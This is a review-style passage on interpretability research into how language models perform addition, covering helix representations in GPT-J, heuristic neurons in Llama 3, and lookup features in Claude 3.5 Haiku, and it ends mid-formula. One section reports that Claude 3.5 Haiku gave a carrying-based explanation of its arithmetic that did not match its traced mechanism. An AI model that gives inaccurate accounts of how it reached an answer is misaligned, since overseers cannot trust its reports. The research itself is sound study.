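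Another network can also supply useful embeddings. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network without attention on addition mod 113 and stopped when it got 30 percent of the test sums right. They then used its embedding table to initialize the embeddings of an eight-layer transformer. The transformer generalized with little delay, and training both networks took about a fifth of the time needed to train the transformer from scratch. These embeddings could change during the transformer's training, unlike those transplanted into GPT-2-small.

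In the same paper, Xu and colleagues compared several ready-made embeddings in a network without attention, again on addition mod 113. With hand-built Fourier embeddings, the network learned the training sums and generalized perfectly at the same time. With embeddings from an OpenAI text model, it memorized first and generalized only after a delay, much as it did when each number was an arbitrary symbol. Pretraining on text therefore does not help with every kind of addition, probably because the periods that suit decimal numbers are of little use for a modulus of 113.

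### Fourier embeddings built by hand

If periodic embeddings are what a network needs, researchers can write them down directly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, did this for ordinary numbers. Their method, Fourier Number Embedding, turns a whole number of any length into a single token and gives it two coordinates for each digit:

φ(x, T) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)], with T = 10, 100, 1000 and so on

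The number 108 is at position 8 on the circles of period 10 and 100, and at position 108 on the circle of period 1,000. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 alone could not distinguish 108 from 8, because both numbers have the same position on all three circles. The circle of period 1,000 distinguishes all numbers below 1,000 in principle, but neighbours on it are only 0.36 degrees apart, so the shorter periods are needed for precision. To produce an answer, the method reads two coordinates for each digit from the network's final vector and chooses the digit with the closest match.

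Like GPT-2-XL, this design uses exact residues, but it replaces the rough estimate of size with more residues. A transformer with 38 million parameters, less than a third the size of GPT-2-small, trained from scratch with these embeddings, outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Of the methods compared, only this one got all of more than 100,000 test problems right. On addition of six-digit decimals, it needed 64 times less training data to reach 99 percent accuracy than ordinary embeddings with one token per digit or group of digits. The project page for *FoNE* also reports 98.4 percent accuracy on integers with up to 50 digits.

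These results confirm that a small network can add exactly without pretraining on text, given suitable number representations. They do not show that the periodic input alone is responsible, because the method also changes how the network produces its answer. It reads off each digit of the answer separately, whereas GPT-2 has to choose the answer from all its number tokens.

Fourier embeddings suit addition particularly well because a network can add the angles on each circle separately. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes addition in this encoding as a simple, local operation, but describes the encoding as unsuitable for general use in language models.

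## Circular number representations in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Zhou and colleagues found periodic number features in a GPT-2-XL model that they had fine-tuned on addition, but they did not determine how the model combines the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without fine-tuning them. They argue that the models represent both numbers as points on circles and add the angles, as in the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described in a one-layer toy network. Kantamneni and Tegmark have strong evidence for the circles, but they could not find the step that adds the angles.

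### The task and the models

On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent. The models did much worse when the prompt was only "a+b=", so the researchers put a short instruction in front of it, such as "Output ONLY a number." All three models represent each operand and each possible sum as a single token.

Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J because its MLPs are easier to interpret, although Llama adds far more accurately. Each GPT-J neuron takes one weighted sum of the residual stream and applies a fixed function to it. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a function to one and multiplies the result by the other.

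### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on single numbers up to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. The vectors had prominent periodic components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The numbers up to 99 also lay close to a straight line along the direction in which the vectors varied most, but the line broke off sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

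They combined the waves and the line in one formula:

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) contains nine values, which are the number a and its two coordinates on each of four circles. The matrix C turns these values into a vector in the residual stream, and the researchers fitted C separately for each layer. With a single circle, the points would wind around a line in a helix, which gives the representation its name.

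The fourth period, 100, is partly an assumption. Waves with long periods were strong in the data, but the researchers chose 100 because people write numbers in base 10. The Fourier analysis is also sensitive to how many numbers it covers, since the peak at period 2 disappears with 361 numbers instead of 360. *Convergent Evolution* shows that peaks alone are weak evidence that a model uses the waves.

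For 37 + 58 = 95, adding the angles on each circle gives the following results.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 58 | Sum of the angles | Possible answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 208.8° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The straight line separates 95 from 195. The units add up to 15, but no step carries a 1. On the circle of period 10, the extra ten is another full turn, and the circle of period 100 includes it automatically. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away from 95 on the larger circle, so precision still requires the shorter periods.

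A model could in principle add numbers using their positions on a line, without circles. To test this in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to its number representations, added pairs of positions on it and took the nearest number as the answer. The line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.997, but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself. A more precise line might do better, since the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch reached 94 percent accuracy, apparently by estimating size alone.

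### Interventions on the helix

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the model's own representation of a number with the fitted one. For 12 + 58, for example, they would overwrite the state at the token 12 with the helix for 37 and measure how much the logit for 95 rises. The table shows the average rise over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

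| Replacement | Rise in the logit of the new answer |
|---|---|
| Full state from the other run | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions of variation (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix achieved 86 percent of the effect of the full state. It also did better than principal component analysis (PCA) with the same number of dimensions. This is a demanding comparison because PCA can use whichever directions the data vary in most, while the helix has to follow a formula.

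Without the line, the effect fell only from 7.21 to 6.83, perhaps because the circle of period 100 already contains most of the information about the size of a two-digit number. In GPT-J, one of that circle's two directions overlaps with the line. The evidence for a separate representation of magnitude is therefore weaker than the evidence for the circles.

The fit also worked on held-out numbers, but it had no effect when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers. Removing the helix's directions from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state, so GPT-J depends on these few directions for addition.

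The helix does not capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers. It again did better than PCA for subtracting 23, but worse for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J presumably uses some further structure for those last three tasks.

A circle of period 100 differs from the digit circles that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 and Mistral. On their circle for the tens digit, 31 and 37 have the same position, whereas on a circle of period 100 they are 21.6 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with only period 100 to GPT-J's representations of the numbers that do not end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on would land. Each landed roughly in its proper place, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95. GPT-J's circle therefore appears to be continuous, though precise only to within a few numbers.

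### From two operands to an answer in GPT-J

GPT-J has 448 attention heads across 28 layers, and 20 of these heads account for 84 percent of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two operands to the last position. Five others, four of them in layers 24 to 26, read the finished sum at the last position and pass it directly to the logits.

The other four heads, in layers 15 to 18, attend to both the operands and the last position, and output the helices of both the operands and the sum. When the researchers restricted all 20 heads to these roles and replaced their outputs with fitted helices, the heads kept almost 80 percent of their combined effect.

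The MLPs at the last position contribute most to the answer, and 11 of the 28 account for 95 percent of their total effect. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix of the sum, helix(a + b), and affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs increasingly affect the logits directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14 to 18 build helix(a + b) and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

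The neurons' responses support this division. Before layer 19, the neurons respond mostly to waves in a and b, and afterwards mostly to waves in a + b. At some layers, the nine-term helix of the sum describes the state at the last position better than 27 PCA directions do.

GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the prompts when the activity of all but its 4,587 most influential neurons (about 1 percent) was replaced with averages.

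They then described the input to each of these neurons with a formula that combines waves in a, b and a + b at the four periods with a linear term for each, using 27 adjustable numbers in total. When they substituted the formulas for the real inputs, the model kept about 75 percent of the accuracy it had with the real ones, which would mean correct answers on about 60 percent of the prompts. The formula captures most of what the neurons respond to but misses enough to make many answers wrong.

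### Why GPT-J is often off by ten

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent.

If the four circles contribute equally to the score of each possible answer to 37 + 58, as in the toy network's scoring rule, the right answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they have the same positions as 95 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. GPT-J doesn't weight the circles equally, but its logits still rise and fall with a period of 10. They also slope downwards as the numbers increase, which explains why answers that are too low are more common.

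An answer that is 10 too low could also come from a missed carry, so such mistakes were ambiguous evidence in the work of Zhou and colleagues. If missed carries caused these mistakes, the units digits would add up to 10 or more in every affected sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry from the units digits were not significantly more common among these mistakes than among GPT-J's other mistakes. They conclude that the mistakes come from how later layers read the answer from the helix. The carry result is good evidence that GPT-J does not simply add column by column and forget carries.

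### Comparison with the toy Clock

In a blog post, also titled *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni writes that the models use "roughly the same algorithm" as a one-layer transformer, and that this gives hope that findings in small models will apply to larger ones. The table compares GPT-J with the network trained on addition mod 113.

| | One-layer toy network | GPT-J |
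|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition mod 113 | Ordinary addition up to 99 + 99 |
| Circles | Five, with frequencies that differ from network to network | Four, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| Magnitude | Not needed | A straight line and the circle of period 100 |
| Moving the operands | Attention in the only layer | Heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 |
| Combining the operands | Partly attention, partly the MLP | Mostly MLPs 14 to 18, by an unknown method |
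| Producing the answer | The MLP's output weights and the unembedding | MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads |

Small transformers trained on addition and pretrained language models that add are most alike in how they represent numbers. Both use a few circles and depend on them to add. The result from small transformers correctly predicted circles in a model with about 25,000 times as many parameters.

No one could have predicted GPT-J's periods from the toy network, and the circles also work together differently in the two models. In the toy network, every circle has a separate position for each of the 113 numbers, but the pairs of numbers that sit next to each other, and so are hard to tell apart, differ from circle to circle. GPT-J's circles are nested. A number's position on the circle of period 100 determines its last digit, which determines its residues mod 5 and mod 2. The shorter periods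 therefore add precision but no new information. Decimal digits are nested in a similar way, and Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal notation.

The toy network also needs its circles to wrap around, since 100 + 20 has to give 7. In ordinary addition, wrapping loses information needed for the answer, so GPT-J must recover it from longer periods or the line. Even the circle of period 100 is too short for sums of 100 or more, because it puts 95 and 195 at the same point. The researchers found that many of the output neurons affect the logits with a period of about 200, which might help to separate the two.

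### The multiplication that nobody isolated in GPT-J

The Clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines to turn the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that GPT-J does the same, but they could not isolate this computation. They still regard the helix for a + b as "compelling evidence" that all three models use the Clock.

That conclusion goes too far. A model could find the sum in another way, for example from many simple rules, and then represent it as it represents any other number. Its last position would then also contain helix(a + b). The experiments show what goes into MLPs 14 to 18 and what comes out. Nanda and colleagues learned roughly as much about the MLP of their toy network.

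The way GPT-J splits addition between attention and MLPs may even be closer to the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that attention in their toy networks only averages the two points, and that the MLP does the rotation. In GPT-J, too, most of the important early heads only deliver the operands, and the MLPs build the helix of the sum. GPT-J's neurons do not multiply two inputs, but Yip and colleagues showed that simple neurons can jointly double the angle of a midpoint. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that result as an example of the many ways a network can carry out such a step.

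Research on small transformers suggests a way to test whether GPT-J uses the Pizza algorithm, in which the score of the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. On a circle of period 2, an odd and an even number are always opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre. Under a pure Pizza algorithm, this circle would contribute nothing to solving 37 + 58 but would contribute fully to solving 37 + 57. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not report such a comparison. GPT-J could also keep the two operands in separate planes, in which case attention would not average them.

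### The weaker fit in Llama

The helix describes the operands well in all three models. But the evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three, where the helix of the sum at the last position is a "considerably worse fit", according to Kantamneni's post.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs allow other methods of addition, and that models probably combine several methods. They cite a rival study that attributes Llama 3 8B's arithmetic to neurons that implement simple rules, some of which look unlike any they found in GPT-J.

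Gating could just as well make the Clock easier, since it supplies the multiplication that GPT-J's neurons lack. *Arithmetic in the Wild* criticizes earlier work for not showing how models compute with such geometry, and suggests that a few gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do so by multiplying their inputs. It also found waves with periods of 20 and 50, which the helix formula leaves out and which may explain some of the poor fit.

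Llama's stages follow a similar order to GPT-J's. Baeumel and colleagues found that attention in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B brings the operands to the last position. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) tested the same model on three-digit sums. From layer 17 onwards, copying the state at the last position from one run to another always transferred the answer, while copying the states at all the other positions had almost no effect.

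Yan also switched off Llama 3's attention from layer 18 onwards, and the model still solved at least 99.9 percent of the sums it had solved before. Switching attention off from layer 17 reduced this share to almost zero. Llama 3 can therefore finish a sum with its MLPs alone once the operands have arrived, whereas in GPT-J a few late attention heads contribute directly to the answer.

Another of Yan's experiments is partly consistent with a circular representation. Yan looked for directions at the last position that would change one digit of the answer. A direction for the units digit that worked with one combination of tens digits generally failed with another, but worked again after a rotation learned from the data. A circle of period 100 would have this effect. On such a circle, for example, the step from 41 to 45 points the opposite way from the step from 91 to 95. But the directions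 for the tens digit also rotated with the hundreds digit, which this circle cannot explain because numbers that differ by 100 share the same point on it. Circles with longer periods might explain it, but Yan did not fit any circles.

### Numbers with more than one token

The helix describes a number within a single token, so it can only partly explain how models add numbers that are split across several tokens. Gemma 2 9B splits 37 into the tokens 3 and 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs further steps to combine the digits before it can use a helix for the whole number. Llama has the same problem with numbers above 999.

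Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found signs of such a step in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They gave it news text with numbers of two to six tokens and trained probes made of sine waves on the state at the last token of each number. The probes recovered the value of the second-to-last token with 99 percent accuracy. For numbers longer than three tokens, accuracy dropped quickly for earlier tokens. The model therefore gathers most of a moderately long number in the state at its last token, but this experiment did not test whether it uses that information to add.

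### Circles in other models

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), citing this work, points out that general models represent numbers on several circles even for ordinary addition. Later studies support that claim better than they support the Clock algorithm.

Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. This is less striking than it sounds, because they chose 63 as the largest number with perfect agreement, but the embeddings of other tokens did not show the same agreement. Probes made of sine waves also recovered numbers from the inner layers of six models, with more than 90 percent accuracy in most cases. Accuracy was lowest in the first and last layers.

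These probes worked on ordinary sentences about times, quantities and measurements, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark used one fixed prompt for each model. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on text. A helix fitted to "a+b=" prompts may likewise include features of the prompt rather than the number.

Štefánik and colleagues also intervened during multiplication and division. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they shifted its state towards a vector that their probe decoded as the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of mistakes in multiplication and 42 percent in division. The experiment shows that later layers can use a wave-like result. Because the vector already contained the correct answer, it doesn't show that the models would calculate better with more precise waves.

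*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like number embeddings in a range of open models but not in OLMo 2 32B, and questioned how far the conclusions of Zhou and colleagues generalize. The later comparison by Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it did not retest OLMo 2 32B.

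## Neuron rules in Llama 3 and lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The helix describes how GPT-J represents two numbers and their sum, but not how its MLPs compute the sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for that step in individual neurons. They concluded that GPT-J, Llama 3 and Pythia do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single algorithm. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found similar partial rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers still dispute whether such rules are an alternative to the Clock algorithm or a more detailed description of the same computation.

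### The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning them. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. Every number and answer fitted in one token. Llama 3 8B got 97 percent of the additions right, but Pythia got only 30 percent and GPT-J 23 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used smaller numbers and put an instruction in the prompt, measured close to 80 percent for both Pythia and GPT-J. Nikankin's team searched for the components behind correct answers using only problems that the model had solved.

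The researchers located the circuit by running the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. Replacing the activity of MLPs had much larger effects than replacing that of attention heads. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough alongside the MLPs. Three of these heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, and they do so for all four operations.

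The first MLP processes the tokens of the problem and adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. The researchers could decode the answer with linear probes only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so they concentrated on the MLPs in those layers.

They checked the circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages and measuring its faithfulness:

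F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that averages replace every component. The addition circuit scored 0.97. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, about 1.5 percent of the total. But the measure is lenient. If the right answer has a logit of 19.5 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 20, NL is 0.975 even though the model answers incorrectly.

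The four operations use overlapping sets of these neurons. On average, two operations shared 54 percent of their combined neurons, or about 70 percent of each operation's own set. This is far more overlap than Baeumel and colleagues found for addition and subtraction in the same model, probably because they selected neurons by how their activity varied with the digits rather than by their effect on the answer. By this measure, Llama 3 reuses its arithmetic components about as much as the toy networks that add and subtract.

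### How the neurons were sorted into rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of the important neurons for every pair of numbers and saw patterns such as stripes and bands. They then defined five types of rule.

| Rule type | Condition | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | A layer-24 neuron fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
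| Remainder | A number or the result has a given residue | A layer-17 neuron fires when a number being added is 2 mod 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | A layer-31 neuron fires when a sum has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | A layer-30 neuron promotes 0 in subtractions |
| Several results | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | Some neurons promote two to four possible answers in divisions |

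Neurons with rules about the result usually act directly, through output vectors that raise the scores of answers that fit the rule. For example, the layer-31 neuron for a 6 in the tens place promotes 164, 163 and 63. Neurons with rules about a single number mostly act indirectly. One layer-16 neuron fires when the first number is small, but the numbers it promotes most, such as 922 and 169, are unrelated to the answer. Later layers presumably use its output.

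A program then matched neurons to rules. For each rule, it compared the problems the rule applied to with an equal number of problems on which a neuron was most active. It assigned the rule to the neuron if the two sets overlapped by at least 60 percent. For rules that act directly, it ranked problems by the neuron's activity multiplied by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. One neuron could match several rules.

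The researchers assigned at least one rule to 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. With so many rules to choose from, some neurons could match one by chance, and a neuron that matches at 60 percent follows its rule only loosely. The researchers also acknowledge choosing the rule types by eye, so the model may divide the problem in ways that people would not think of.

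### How several rules pick one answer

No single rule determines the answer to 226 − 68 = 158. The following table shows how four rules could do so together. The range rule belongs to the layer-24 neuron, and the other three illustrate types of rule that the researchers found. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 158 | 157 | 153 | 168 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
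| Tens digit 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Residue 3 mod 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the model itself, many more neurons contribute, with unequal weights. The model picks the right answer because it is the only one that fits all the rules, even though each rule alone also supports many wrong answers. So the model can still answer correctly if it loses a few neurons or if some neurons sometimes fail to fire.

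### What the ablations show

If the rules work like this, removing all neurons with one rule should mainly harm the problems that rule applies to. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 problems that fitted it and 100 that did not, all of which Llama 3 8B had solved. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the problems that fitted. The average fall was 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The model still solved most of the problems, as expected if several other rules support each answer.

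In a second experiment, the researchers looked up which rules applied to a particular problem and removed the neurons that best matched them. In all four models, this hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules.

These results show that the labels predict which problems a neuron matters for, but they are weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. The program assigned direct rules partly by how strongly a neuron promotes the right answer, and removing such neurons would harm a model however it computed that answer.

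The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of rules did not cause the errors. But together, these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less than they did on the problems it got right. Some neurons apparently failed to fire when they should have, or promoted the right answer too little.

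### When the rules appear in training

Toy networks that learn addition mod 113 first memorize their training sums and later replace memorization with the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a language model goes through a similar change by examining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000, the last.

They found no such replacement. The neurons that follow rules in the finished model developed those rules gradually, some by the first checkpoint examined. At each checkpoint, the neurons whose rules lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rule neurons' total contribution. The remaining rules mattered less and later faded. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem's rules reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, while removing randomly chosen important neurons reduced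 it much less.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is "unlikely" at any stage of training. But their evidence starts about a sixth of the way through training, so it cannot rule out an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. It also comes from a model that solves fewer than a third of these additions even when fully trained.

### Symbols, words and code

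A toy network handles sums in only one format, but a language model may be given the same sum in symbols, as a word problem or in code, and it is often more accurate in one format than in another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B solved 97 percent of a set of multiplications written in Python, 75 percent of those written in symbols and 65 percent of those written as word problems. The researchers tested whether each format has its own neurons.

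The experiments covered Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. For each of the three formats, they used patching to rank neurons in the later MLPs by their effect on the answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and less among lower-ranked neurons, so the neurons with the largest effect are also the least tied to a format. In Llama 3 8B, probe accuracy on the answer first exceeded 50 percent at layer 19 in all three formats.

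Naganna and colleagues then replaced all the other neurons in these MLPs with averages. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons were nearly as faithful as the full model when drawn from lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed the answers, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The earlier layers and all the attention heads stayed intact throughout, so these results show only that the shared neurons are sufficient for the last stage of the computation.

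One experiment used arithmetic problems that the model got wrong in symbols but solved in another format. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

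The experiment shows that the later layers use the shared neurons the same way in every format. The researchers conclude that the model fails because these neurons are in the wrong state, not because another format uses a different circuit. But the activity copied from a successful run already carries information about the right answer, so the fault could lie in an earlier, format-specific step, such as working out which numbers to add.

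The shared neurons also mostly kept the same rules across formats. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 54 percent of these neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, and the lists of rules for any two formats overlapped by 83 percent on average. For the other operations, only 20 to 25 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly. Almost 80 percent of the rule labels for addition written in symbols concerned the result rather than the numbers being added, which is relevant to whether these neurons compute the sum or respond to it.

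### Arithmetic circuits and language circuits

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that arithmetic and language circuits in pretrained models overlap too little for sharing to explain why these models might add less neatly than toy networks. They compared circuits for ten tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit consists of connections between components, usually the 2.5 percent that contribute most to a task.

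The circuit a model used depended more on the task than on the text of the prompt. Models used much the same circuit to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 whether the expression appeared in symbols or in words, but a different one to spell out the expression without calculating it. The researchers also ran the models on one task with only the circuit for another intact. Circuits for calculation did poorly on subject-verb agreement and other language tasks, and circuits for language tasks did poorly on calculation.

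Kisako and colleagues had expected the most overlap between the circuits for two tasks that both require parsing. One task was to identify which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and the other was to identify the head word of a phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". Neither circuit could do the other's task. The circuit for finding the first step in an expression also worked imperfectly for calculating the result. The researchers suggest that the models may not work through such expressions step by step, and may instead use a bag of heuristics.

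The circuits are not completely separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also calculate reasonably well, although this may be because 2.5 percent of connections is more than spelling requires. Two circuits can also share few connections and still depend on the same few important ones. These two circuit studies from 2026 also don't cover the latest models, since the newest they include, the Qwen3 family, came out in 2025.

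### The sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers used a different method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using up to 30 million features. Only a few hundred of these features are active on any token, and they are usually easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which active features strengthened which others, and checked the main links by suppressing features in the model itself. The second network had a reconstruction error of about 22 percent, so these traces leave out part of the computation.

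For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the trace had two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum and led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which handled the last digit, a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so this interpretation does not always work.

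No part of this trace carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The last-digit path produces only the 5 of 15, and the estimate of the total already includes the other 10. The estimate must therefore be accurate to within about 5, because an estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95.

### Lookup features outside arithmetic prompts

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements where each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active just before the model predicts that an observation starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. In a financial table where costs rise by just under 9,000 per row, it is active where they go from 26,880 to 35,820.

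In the most surprising example, the prompt is a list of academic references and the model predicts a publication year. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995. Its volume numbers count from 1959, so a model that has learned this can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. The trace for this prompt contained the lookup feature for 6 and 9, four other kinds of feature from the ordinary sums, and features for journals founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

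Changing the feature had the expected effect on a prompt with no plus sign, which is stronger evidence of reuse than if the feature were only active in many texts. Unlike a toy network, the language model also has to recognize that the next number is a sum and find the two numbers to add, one of which doesn't appear in the text. The researchers have not explained how it does this.

The same features can also produce an intermediate result. In the Python statement "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But here they also activate features for multiplying 9 by 3, and the model answers 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine whether the model outputs a sum or uses it in a further step.

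### The model's own description of its method

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in ordinary conversation and then asked how it had found the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer prompt, they found the same estimate and lookup features as before.

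They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever helped it predict the right number, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its computation.

The traces are incomplete, so they do not rule out a carrying step. But suppressing features changed the answers roughly as the two-path account predicts, whereas the only sign of carrying was the model's own description. A model's description of how it adds is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism when it answers immediately. If it writes out the columns and the carries before answering, it can use those digits in the computation because they become part of its input.

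### Comparison with an exact algorithm for any length

Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both add by combining partial rules, and each reuses many of its components in different kinds of text. Haiku's reused components include lookup features that produce the last digit of the sum of two digits, as SA does in the algorithm of the small networks studied by Quirke and colleagues.

The models differ in how they account for carries. The toy algorithm resolves them with one rule that works for every column, so it covers numbers of any length. Haiku's estimate of 92 works only if its error is small compared with 10. For two ten-digit numbers, a single estimate that accurate would need a relative error of less than one part in a billion. The model would therefore have to work on one group of digits at a time and still find the carries between groups. No one has found a rule in these models that would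 do this for numbers of every length.

The studies could not have found one either, because they used numbers that each fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a separate token for each digit might lead to different conclusions. The toy networks do not fully meet the standard, because each handles numbers of only one length.

Results on longer problems also suggest that some language models lack a general procedure. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. The model did well with two numbers but solved at most 12 percent of the three-number problems. In 62 percent of cases, the logit lens showed at most one of the three numbers among the top predictions after attention. The model may therefore fail because it doesn't move all the numbers to the last position, rather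 than because of the rules that combine them.

### A rival to the Clock, or a closer view of it

Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. In their account, no common procedure connects the rules. Deng, in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, similarly concludes that models trained on multiplication first learn shortcuts that depend on few input tokens and later add more complex ones, without learning the algorithm.

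Kantamneni and Tegmark, on the other hand, describe one procedure, in which the model combines the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum. Many of the rules could be parts of it. A neuron that reads a wave and fires only near its peak looks exactly like a rule. If s is the sum, then

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 3)/5) − 0.5)

is positive when s has residue 3 mod 5 and zero for every other whole number. In the same way,

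ReLU(cos(2π(s − 54.5)/100) − 0.95)

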